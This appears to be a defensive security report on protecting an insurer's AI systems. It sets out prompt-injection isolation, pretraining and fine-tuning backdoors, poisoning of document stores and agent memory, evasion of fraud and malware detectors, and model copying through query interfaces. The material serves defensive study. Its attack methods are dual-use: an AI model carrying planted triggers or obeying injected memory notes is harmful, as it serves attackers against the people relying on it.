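At 5% each, it would be about 90%. The insurer will probably gain more by asking less often. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans.

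If the assistant writes the summary that a person reads before approving a payment, a planted instruction can make a bad payment look routine. The approval screen should instead show the old and new amounts from the claims database beside the original invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an email can carry stolen data in characters that the reviewer cannot see. Software should remove those characters before anyone approves the message.

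### Redesigning the insurer's assistant

The original assistant had 36 paths for data theft because one model read outside content, searched private stores and sent messages. The insurer now splits the assistant into a reader and an actor. It also removes the tool for loading web addresses, which was both an outside source and an outbound channel. The remaining sources that outsiders can write to are mail, supplier documents and claim attachments.

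The reader does two jobs, in separate runs. When a message arrives, the reader fills in a form and has access only to that message and its attachments. When an adjuster asks a question, the reader may search all three private stores, within the adjuster's access rights, but its answer goes only to the adjuster's screen, which shows plain text and loads no images or links.

Adjusters send the actor instructions, and the reader sends it completed forms. The actor can use documents that staff wrote and the fixed fields of the claims database. It cannot search mailboxes, which hold messages from outsiders, or read a claimant's description of an accident. It can amend claims, write to the supplier portal and send standard letters to the address on a claim.

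| Part | Outside sources | Private stores | Outbound channels | Paths for theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, filling in a form | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader, answering an adjuster | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The form still links the reader to the actor, so the insurer has to restrict what it can carry. It has three fields:

- the kind of request: repair cost, accident date, new document, complaint or other
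- a repair total in whole euros, from 0 to 20,000
- an accident date within the policy year

Software finds the claim from the sender's address, so the reader doesn't choose it. The number of possible forms is 5 × 20,001 × 365, or about 36.5 million, and the most information a form can carry is

log₂(36.5 million) ≈ 25 bits

A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry almost 17 bits, so the whole form holds about as much information as one and a half tokens, which is too little for a planted instruction.

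Suppose a customer writes that a repair cost €2,100 instead of the estimated €1,900. The reader returns "repair cost" and 2,100. Software confirms that both values are valid and passes them to the actor, which looks up the claim and proposes an increase of €200. The policy service checks the amount, the claims database records the change, and the actor sends a standard letter. If the customer's email also contained a hidden instruction to send out a medical report, that instruction would not reach the actor.

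The form-filling run must not have access to the private stores. Otherwise a planted instruction could make the reader encode part of a private record in the repair total, and the actor might then send that number to a garage. The labels on stored documents must also be correct. If one source written by an outsider were labelled as staff writing, the actor would again have 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 paths for theft. An adjuster could also undo the separation by copying the reader's answer into an instruction to the actor, a manual form of boundary laundering. The insurer can reduce this risk by having adjusters instruct the actor through menus and number fields.

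The assistant can no longer look things up on the web, write its own replies to customers or handle a letter that doesn't fit the form. Suppose 500 messages arrive each day and 30% of them fall under "other". Adjusters then have 150 to deal with, which takes ten hours of staff time a day at four minutes each. The insurer could add more kinds of request as it learns which ones are common, provided that each new field has a limited set of values.

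### False values in permitted fields

The redesign prevents outsiders from giving the actor instructions, but they can still give it false information. An outsider could send a forged invoice that charges €20,000 for a €2,000 repair, with no hidden text. The reader would extract the total correctly, and the form would accept it. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading inputs from the attacks their method is meant to stop.

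Their shopping prototype suggests a partial remedy. Its reader gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, and the privileged agent uses the median scores, so one dishonest review has little effect. The insurer has only one invoice for each repair, but it can compare the total with the median for similar repairs and send unusual invoices to an adjuster.

A careful fraudster will stay below any limit. If the actor can raise a payout by up to €250 without approval, a garage that sends 40 inflated invoices in a month can gain

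40 × €250 = €10,000

A limit of €1,000 a month for each garage would reduce this to a tenth. Once a garage reached the limit, an adjuster would have to approve every further increase.

Some values are too dangerous to accept from a form. A false bank account number could redirect a payout, so the insurer leaves that field out and confirms changes by calling the customer on a number it already holds. If a policy began on 3 March, a false correction of the accident date from 1 March to 4 March would make an uninsured loss appear insured, so the actor should pass any date change that affects cover to an adjuster, along with the original claim.

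## Protecting training data, document stores and memory from poisoning

Data poisoning can affect thousands of later decisions and go unnoticed for years, whereas a forged invoice affects one payout. The insurer needs to protect four kinds of data from poisoning, and different people can write to each.

| Data | Who can write to it | How a change reaches the output | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
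| A supplier's pretraining data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Training changes the model's parameters | Until later training removes it or the supplier replaces the model |
| The insurer's fine-tuning or retraining data | Claimants, through claims; adjusters, through labels; staff with database access | Training changes the parameters of the insurer's own model | Through every retraining that uses the same records |
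| The document store | Staff, and anyone who sends mail, supplier documents or claim attachments | The search places a passage in the prompt | Until someone removes the document |
| An agent's stored memory | The user, and anyone whose text the agent reads before it saves a note | The agent loads the note into later prompts | Until someone deletes the note and any others based on it |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of an LLM's training, in which it learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The insurer's assistant has no memory yet, but many assistants now save notes from one conversation to use in the next.

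The attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, which is general degradation. Random labels in the fraud model's training data would do this. A targeted error changes the result only for inputs the attacker has chosen, such as claims from one garage. A backdoor leaves the model's behaviour normal until a trigger appears in the input. If f is the model that clean data would have produced and g is the poisoned one, a backdoor with trigger t means that

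g(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary inputs x, but g(x + t) = the attacker's chosen output

An ordinary accuracy test can reveal poisoning that makes a model less accurate overall. It will probably miss backdoors and targeted attacks, because the test data are unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger or many of the inputs the attacker chose.

### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data.

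The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times, which made 72 models.

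The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document started with some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that a poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

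250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Later training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters that researchers had taught to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. After at least 1,700 training steps without poison, the trigger worked less often. The rate of decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they had only three cases to compare and drew no conclusion about why.

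The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. An attacker who wanted the insurer's assistant to raise a payout would have to teach it something more specific, which might take more documents. The researchers did not put their pretrained models through the full later training that turns a raw model into a product.

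### Whether a backdoor survives later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a worse behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They also included the later training, using only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command.

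The attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests to the agent with 4 billion parameters when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

These results came from far more than 250 documents. The smallest test used 2,500 poisoned documents, and the rare string then worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. The main tests used roughly 500,000, or 200 times as many. The team did not test the file path with smaller amounts. A few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish, but there is no evidence yet that so few can make it reliably take a harmful action.

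An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality pages:

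0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have a comment section. Automated software could do that, although moderators and spam filters would stop some of the comments. Attackers can also use expired web domains, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Australian, British and New Zealand partners. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what the next developer downloads from it. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset can cost about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60.

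Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over a competitor, and found that larger models kept less of it after later training. At 1.3 billion parameters, the poison shifted the model's preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining but by only 2.6 points after instruction training. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose larger models kept more. One likely reason is that instruction training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general preference but not a response to one particular trigger. The two teams also used different model sizes and training methods, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen in a much larger model.

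The insurer rents its LLM and cannot inspect the pretraining data. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It works because poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be prompted to repeat them. It found backdoors in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms. But it needs the model's files, so the insurer could use it only on a model it had downloaded. It also works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

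The remaining protection comes from the limits on what the assistant can do. The form that the assistant's reader passes to its actor is too small to hold a planted instruction, but it could hold a trigger for one already in the model, such as a repair total of exactly €13,337. The policy service would still check the resulting amendment and stop it if it exceeded the limit for that claim or garage.

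### Fine-tuning an LLM on company data

If the insurer fine-tuned an LLM on past letters to write in the company's style, customers and garages would have written part of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference to the attack's success.

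*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at around 50 poisoned examples, for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attack worked less well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, which learned to answer the trigger with "Sure" but then stopped without producing anything harmful.

Fifty letters is a small number for an insurer that receives 500 messages a day. The insurer could instead fine-tune its model on letters written by its own staff, after removing any passages quoted from outsiders.

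### How honest claims can poison the fraud model

Suppose that, before one of the fraud model's monthly retrainings, 20 claims from the past year shared a rare pattern, such as a two-week-old policy, a particular make of car and a repair at a newly opened garage. All 20 were fraudulent. Claims that score above 10% go to an adjuster for review, and those above 20% go to an investigator.

A fraud ring then files 300 small, harmless claims with the same pattern. The damage is real and the amounts are correct, so adjusters pay the claims and label them legitimate. The recorded fraud rate for the pattern becomes

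20 / (20 + 300) = 6.25%

If the model is a basic logistic regression with a yes-or-no feature for the pattern, training makes the average score of these claims equal to their recorded fraud rate. More complicated models usually produce an average close to that rate. The ring can now file a large false claim with the pattern, and it will probably score below 10%, so no adjuster will review it. The ring needed only 181 of the 300 claims to bring the rate below 10%.

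The ring relies on adjusters to label honest claims correctly, which makes the attack hard to catch with the usual checks on data quality.

| Check | What it would find | Would it reveal the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fraud rate for the month | A fall from 1% to 0.999% | No |
| Second review of adjusters' labels | 300 correct labels | No |
| Search for altered records | No alterations | No |
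| Number of claims with each pattern | 300 in a month, when about two would be normal | Yes |
| Old and new models' scores for past frauds | A fall from nearly 100% to about 6% for the 20 frauds | Yes |
| Links between claimants | Shared addresses, bank accounts or garages | Probably |

A second review of labels is still worth having, because it would catch a dishonest adjuster. If an adjuster had labelled 300 fraudulent claims as honest and a colleague rechecked a random 2% of labels, the chance of finding at least one false label would be

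1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

The NSA guidance suggests that sudden changes are more likely to be an attack, while slow ones are more likely to be data drift, the gradual change in claims that makes retraining necessary. A patient fraud ring could exploit this rule by filing 25 claims a month. The rate would fall from 100% to 44% in the first month, but only from 10.3% to 9.1% between the seventh and eighth months, which would be enough to cross the threshold. The insurer should therefore compare each new model with a fixed earlier one as well as with last month's.

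An alarm can go off when nobody has attacked the model. The insurer might have started selling policies through a car dealer whose honest customers match the pattern. If software automatically deleted their claims from the training data, the model would keep flagging those customers as suspicious. A person should investigate before the insurer drops the records.

The insurer can also limit how much any one policyholder affects the model. If ten people filed the 300 claims and training used no more than three from each, the fraud rate for the pattern would be 20/50, or 40%, and adjusters would still review those claims. But if 100 policyholders filed three claims each, the limit would not remove any of them.

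The NSA also recommends diluting a small number of poisoned examples with clean data. That can help against general degradation, but it would do little here. Another million ordinary claims would leave the pattern at 20 frauds out of 320, because none of them share it. This probably also explains why 100 times as much clean data barely weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted during fine-tuning. Training on clean examples without the trigger does little to change the model's response to it.

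### Planting false answers in a document store

Text planted in a document store can change an LLM's answers without the model being trained on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024, later published at USENIX Security) showed that a few planted texts can be enough. The researchers chose 100 factual questions for each of three large stores and picked a wrong answer to each question. They planted five texts per question, without seeing the store's contents or sending queries to its search software or LLM. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

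| Store | Texts in the store | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, from Wikipedia | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, from Wikipedia | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO, from web pages | 8.8 million | 91% | 92% |

A planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to the false answer. A large store offers little protection, because the search passes only a few passages to the model. In these tests the search returned five passages for each question. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of them were planted, so the model had almost no correct text to compare them with.

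The models are old, and newer ones might more often reject a false statement about a well-known fact. They would be less likely to reject one about the insurer's own rules. Suppose the insurer pays up to €45 a day for a hire car, and a garage sends in five documents that give the limit as €90. An adjuster asks the assistant what the limit is, and the search returns all five. The model could not learn from public sources that they are wrong, and a filter for planted instructions would miss the documents because they contain no instructions.

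*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that needs only one planted text per question, and reports that it works better than earlier attacks. In the October 2026 catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, 12 of 38 attacks on RAG systems enter when the system takes in documents.

Defences have not kept up with attacks. Xu and colleagues reviewed research up to April 2026 and found 42 papers whose main attack planted content before the search, but only four whose main defence protected the store itself. Many other defences examine passages after the search and rely on poisoned text looking unusual, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits its surroundings. Nearly half of the attack papers (31 of 64) described attacks meant to affect questions or records that the attacker did not know in advance, but only two of 56 defence papers dealt with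 that problem.

The insurer can protect answers about its own rules without recognising poisoned documents. Its document store should record who wrote each document, and the system should search only documents approved by authorised staff when answering questions about company rules. The garage's five texts would then never reach the prompt, however well they matched the question.

For questions that need outside documents, such as typical repair costs, the system can limit each sender to one passage. It can also have the model answer from each passage separately and take the majority answer. With both measures, an attacker would need three senders to control a majority of five passages. RobustRAG, one of the defences Xu and colleagues cover, also combines results from the retrieved passages, with a guarantee that holds up to a set number of corrupted passages. Garages working together could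 still outvote the honest ones, and even without an attacker, the majority answer can be wrong if several outdated passages outnumber a single correct one.

### Planting notes in an agent's memory

An instruction planted in an email normally has no effect after the conversation ends, but if the agent saves it as a note, it can affect conversations weeks later, even after the email is gone. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks that require little access. In an attack called MINJA, the attacker plants harmful records in the agent's memory just by sending it ordinary queries. In another, eTAMP, the attacker only changes a web page that the agent visits.

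Reported success rates for these attacks depend on the test conditions and on which cases are counted. MINJA's developers reported that over 95% of their attempts planted a record and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that most of those tests took place in idealised conditions. Some studies count only cases where the agent has already saved the planted note. If an agent saves a planted note 30% of the time and a saved note works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 24% of the time.

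Companies have already tried to poison AI assistants' memories outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that it had checked 60 days of email traffic for links to AI assistants and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation. Many were behind buttons for summarising a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses looking for publicity, and free tools had made the links easy to produce. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported.

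A garage could use the same method to make an adjuster's assistant recommend it for repairs. As Microsoft suggests, the insurer can search its mail and web logs for AI assistant links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Staff can also check their assistants' saved notes.

Checking notes when the agent saves them catches simpler attacks, but according to *MemPoison* (2026), it is much less effective when the harm comes from a combination of notes or appears only in a certain context. For example, one note might record that a garage is an approved repairer, and another that invoices from approved repairers need no second check. Each could pass for a normal business rule, but together they would exempt the garage's invoices from that check.

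An agent can also lose track of where a note came from. If it summarises a stranger's email and saves the summary, it may later treat the summary as its own knowledge. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and shows that an attacker can also do it by having a trusted tool repeat a claim or by making several sources appear to agree. Up to 68% of laundering attacks succeeded against existing defences. The researchers' system attaches a tamper-evident record of origin when the agent first saves a note, and the note's ability to trigger actions depends on that origin. No attack succeeded against the system on any of eight leading models. The researchers tested it on their own benchmark, but the principle is sound, because rewording a note does not change who first supplied the information. The record does not show whether the information is true,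 so a garage could still lie about its own prices.

Saving fewer notes also helps prevent poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that save and retrieve notes freely do better on long tasks but are easier to poison. If the insurer gives its assistant a memory, it could limit the memory to an adjuster's display preferences and open tasks, with an expiry date on each note. Facts about claims belong in the claims database, where the insurer already controls who can change them.

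### From provenance records to rollback

Most of these defences depend on knowing where data came from. The NSA guidance recommends a provenance database, which records the origin of each item and every later change. The database accepts new entries, but nobody can alter old ones without detection. For each claim, the insurer would record the claimant, the broker, the adjuster who chose the label and the date. If one of the fraud ring's 300 claims aroused suspicion, the insurer could then find the rest in minutes.

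Hashes and digital signatures protect data after it arrives. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A signature shows who approved that version. The NSA advises signing the original data, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the run should stop until someone has audited the data. These measures would reveal an intruder's edits to last year's labels, but they can't show whether a document was accurate when it was signed.

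The insurer should also restrict who can add or change data. Adjusters need to label the claims assigned to them, but have no reason to edit the assembled training set. The legal team can own the policy wordings, and the assistant should not be able to write to the approved part of the document store. The person who prepares a training set should not be the one who approves it.

New data then waits in quarantine while software checks it. The NSA recommends checking a dataset before accepting it and again whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. The insurer can hold back just the unusual groups of claims, since holding back every claim for three months would keep its fraud model three months behind. The 300 suspicious claims are 0.1% of a month's 300,000, so delaying them would have very little effect on the model.

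After training, the insurer tests the new model on a trusted reference set, such as 5,000 past claims that investigators have confirmed as honest or fraudulent. It should compare results for each pattern separately. If the new model missed all 20 of the frauds with the rare pattern, overall accuracy would fall by only

20 / 5,000 = 0.4 percentage points

Some of the confirmed frauds should stay out of the training data. A complex model can memorise its training examples, so it might still score the old frauds correctly while missing new ones.

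If a test fails or someone discovers an attack later, the insurer needs to return to an earlier version, so it should keep each month's model with the exact data and software that produced it. It must also remove the poisoned records, or the next retraining would bring the problem back. Finally, it must review the decisions that the poisoned model made. Over three months that could be 900,000 claims, but the insurer could use the provenance records to pick out the few with the affected pattern. Cleaning up a document store or a memory includes deleting summaries and notes derived from the false text.

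### Whether the threat justifies the cost

Most evidence of serious poisoning comes from laboratories, so an insurer with a limited budget could reasonably deal with confirmed attacks first. Filing 300 claims to shift a fraud model is also slow and expensive for an attacker.

But victims may not notice poisoning, even when they test their models. Hu and colleagues trained models with 4 billion parameters, and after pretraining the poisoned ones scored 58.5% on standard tests, while the clean one scored 58.3%. Microsoft could find the promotional links because their web addresses contained obvious words. A false repair price in an invoice has no such marker, and the insurer would probably assume it was a mistake.

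The insurer can justify many of the controls without knowing how common poisoning is, because they also catch ordinary errors. For example, the NSA describes a data field that changes from miles to kilometres. Tests against a reference set could reveal the change, and a saved earlier version would let the insurer undo it. A backdoor scanner has a narrower use, so it is harder to justify unless the insurer runs downloaded models.

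The insurer should protect the retraining data and the document store first, because it controls both and outsiders can already write to them. Memory can wait until the insurer decides to add it. For pretraining data, the insurer has to rely mainly on its supplier's evidence and on limiting what the assistant can do.

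## Protecting models from evasion, copying and data extraction

An attacker who cannot change a model's training data can still attack the finished model. A fraudster can adjust a false claim until it gets a low fraud score, and a broker can copy the model through the portal. In both cases the model works as the insurer intended, so there is no planted instruction or altered record to find.

### Evasion and feasible changes

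In an evasion attack, the attacker starts with an input x and looks for the smallest or cheapest change δ that makes the model f give the result the attacker wants. The insurer sends claims that score above 20% to an investigator, so a fraudster has to solve this problem:

minimise cost(δ) subject to f(x + δ) ≤ 20% and x + δ ∈ F

F is the set of feasible inputs, which the attacker can really submit and which still serve the attacker's purpose.

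The two-feature fraud model introduced earlier scored a claim on a two-week-old policy with two earlier claims at 27%. Lowering the score to 20% requires z to fall from −1 to −1.39. Each earlier claim adds 1 to z, so the smallest change mathematically is to have 0.39 fewer earlier claims. That is impossible, and the insurer keeps the claims history. But the fraudster can wait 16 days before claiming, which lowers the score to about 5%.

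Evasion attacks are most feasible with images, because an attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. They are harder when the change must be made to a physical object and captured by a camera, but Vassilev and colleagues describe printed glasses frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that fooled a road-sign detector.

Malware altered to evade a detector still has to work. Attackers usually add harmless code, because removing code could break the program. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked whether altered Android apps still behaved as before. One earlier attack successfully built only four of 100 altered apps, and none of the four ran properly. Of 50 altered apps published by another attack's developers, eight still worked. The team's own method makes smaller changes, and 46 of its 50 apps worked. The method also roughly halved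 the number of commercial scanners that detected the apps.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of research on data in rows and columns, describes three kinds of limit on how an attacker can alter a record: fields the attacker cannot change, permitted values for each field, and dependencies between fields. For example, a claimant can choose the amount and date of a false insurance claim, but the total must match the items on the invoice.

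### Testing fraud models with realistic changes

Researchers can easily underestimate evasion if they apply these limits only at the end of a test. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicted loan defaults, with full knowledge of the model. In valid loan records, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term. The researchers first let the attack change any field and discarded invalid records afterwards, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When they instead corrected the instalment after every step and allowed changes only to fields a borrower controls, the average rose to 2,832.3, all of them valid.

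Data on online payments gave the opposite result. The attack succeeded 93.7 times on average when it had to produce valid categories, such as a single card type, but only 4.3 times when it was also limited to changing fields a real attacker controls. Most of the useful information was in fields that attackers could not edit.

The insurer can therefore make evasion harder by relying more on information the claimant cannot change, such as the claims history. This can make the model less accurate. If the insurer dropped the age of the policy from its model, nobody could evade it by waiting, but the model would miss more fraud on new policies.

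### Evasion with little knowledge of the model

Attackers can evade a malware detector without seeing its scores or knowing how it works. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven Android malware detectors that returned only "malicious" or "benign". Their software was first trained against a substitute detector, built from different data, to learn which changes to try and when to query the real one. It got 78.8% of the malware past the detectors within 20 queries. Simply reusing files that had fooled the substitute got 43.3% through.

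Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, attacked network intrusion detectors. Their attacker sends harmless data with the same packet sizes and timing as the real attack and waits for a reply, which shows only whether the traffic got through. The attack succeeded more than 96.65% of the time against six detectors in 80 scenarios.

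A fraudster gets similar feedback when the insurer pays one claim promptly and investigates another. But each attempt needs a policy and a plausible loss, and a failed attempt attracts an investigator, so making twenty attempts is much harder with insurance claims than with malware. If the broker portal scored draft claims, though, a dishonest broker could try hundreds of versions without filing a claim.

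An attack may have a high success rate partly because the model is sensitive to any change. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, on data from network devices. With the largest changes allowed, the attack succeeded 64.7% of the time, while random changes of the same size succeeded 26.1% of the time. The researchers did not check whether the altered records could be real traffic, so neither figure is an estimate of how many real attacks would get through.

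Commercial products may also be harder to fool than research models. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted altered malware well, but some other products were highly vulnerable.

Real attackers often use much simpler methods than mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the model had classified with low confidence. They found 100 evasion attempts, in which attackers had used tricks such as cropping or blurring images. In another case, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. The insurer should expect fraudsters to wait out the first month of a policy or keep amounts below a known limit more often than they run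 attack software.

### Adversarial training and other defences

Adversarial training adds attack examples to the training data with their correct labels. The insurer could take a confirmed fraudulent claim, change the fields the claimant controls and keep the label "fraudulent". The model then learns to recognise the altered claim as fraud too.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with clipping, which pulls extreme values back into a normal range before they reach the model. They measured PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks the cases it is meant to detect above the others. The attacks in the table kept records valid and changed only fields an attacker controls.

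| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

About 20% of the loans defaulted, so a random ranking would score about 0.20. The attack pushed the undefended model below that score, and adversarial training reversed the damage. Clipping never helped, probably because a realistic attack can work without extreme values. The researchers used statistical limits on the size of each change rather than limits based on its cost to a fraudster, so the table cannot show which attacks would be profitable.

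Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. In the malware tests by McFadden and colleagues, it cut the success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the model to between 9.9% and 16.3%. But the detectors' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of use. Training also takes longer, because software has to generate new attacks as the model improves. For the insurer, the extra errors could be false alarms. If its model wrongly flagged 1.5% of honest claims instead of 1%, investigators would have about 50 more claims to check each day.

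The protection also covers only the kinds of change in the training examples. When McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against half of the available modifications, attacks using that half succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the attacker could use all the modifications, the rate rose to 91.3%.

Ordinary retraining can also weaken the protection. A fixed attack that succeeded 0.1% of the time against the hardened detectors succeeded 19.4% of the time after they were retrained on new data without attack examples. Adding fresh attack examples at each update kept the rate at 0.6%, and accuracy was almost as high as with ordinary updates. The insurer retrains its fraud model every month, so it should generate new attack examples each time.

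Two other defences can give mathematical guarantees. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which guarantees the result for changes up to a certain size. This requires many runs per decision and usually lowers accuracy. Formal verification proves that no change within a set range can alter the result, but it is too slow for large models. Both guarantees cover only the specified changes, and the attack by Liu and colleagues evaded even a detector with certified protection.

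The insurer can also investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims. If it checked 1% of them, a fraud ring that filed 40 false claims with low scores would have a

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

chance of facing at least one investigation. This would add up to 100 checks a day, nearly all of them on honest claims. But no change to a claim can reduce its chance of selection, and the results would show the insurer how many frauds its model misses.

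### Copying the fraud model through the portal

A copy of the fraud model would let a fraudster test claims in private. Suppose the model were a logistic regression with 40 inputs, and the portal returned exact scores. A broker could convert each score p into a linear equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + β

The broker knows p and the inputs x, but not the 40 weights w or the constant β. With 41 suitable claims, the broker has 41 equations and can solve for all 41 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on Amazon's machine learning service in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

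Three claims are enough to copy the two-feature model. An old policy with no earlier claims scores 0.669%, so z and β are both −5. A new policy with no earlier claims scores 4.743%, or z = −3, so a new policy adds 2 to z. An old policy with one earlier claim scores 1.799%, or z = −4, so each earlier claim adds 1 to z.

If the portal rounded scores to whole percentages, these three claims would score 1%, 5% and 2%. With a = 1 for a new policy (otherwise 0) and b for the number of earlier claims, the broker would get

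z = −4.60 + 1.65a + 0.70b

This copy gives the claim on a two-week-old policy with two earlier claims a score of 18% instead of 27%, so a fraudster who trusted it would be caught. But rounding hides much less when scores are near 50%. The broker could instead submit old policies with five and four earlier claims, and a new policy with three. These score 50%, 27% and 50%, and the copy is then almost exact:

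z = −4.97 + 1.99a + 0.99b

Rounding costs honest brokers very little, but it does not stop an attacker who chooses queries carefully.

Hiding the scores altogether works better. Tramèr and colleagues could still make copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, but copying some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries. A model that takes 41 queries to copy with exact scores could then take about 4,100. If the insurer also limited each broker to 50 queries a day, copying that model would take one broker 82 days instead of a single day, or ten brokers working together just over eight days. Honest brokers would lose information they may use to advise customers, and the busiest would have to wait.

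Monthly retraining makes an old copy of a model less accurate, but the copy can still help an attacker. McFadden and colleagues practised on malware detectors from one year and attacked similar detectors from another. Their attack still succeeded 96.6% of the time, the same as when the years matched.

The insurer's actual fraud model consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies a claim through a series of yes-or-no tests. No single equation describes the model, so copying it takes many more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,150 and 4,013 queries to copy two models that each had a single tree. The longer attack took 35 minutes.

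Explanations can help an attacker copy a tree-based model. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as "we would not have referred this claim if the policy had been 30 days old". This reveals one of the model's cut-offs. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed how to use such explanations to copy a tree-based model exactly. If feature i has sᵢ cut-offs, their method needs at most

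2 × (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) … (sₘ + 1) − 1

steps, each of which asks for an explanation. With ten cut-offs on each of three features, that is 2,661. With six such features it is about 3.5 million, so an exact copy of a model with 40 inputs could be out of reach. However, the attacker can stop early with an approximate copy, which may be good enough to get claims below the threshold.

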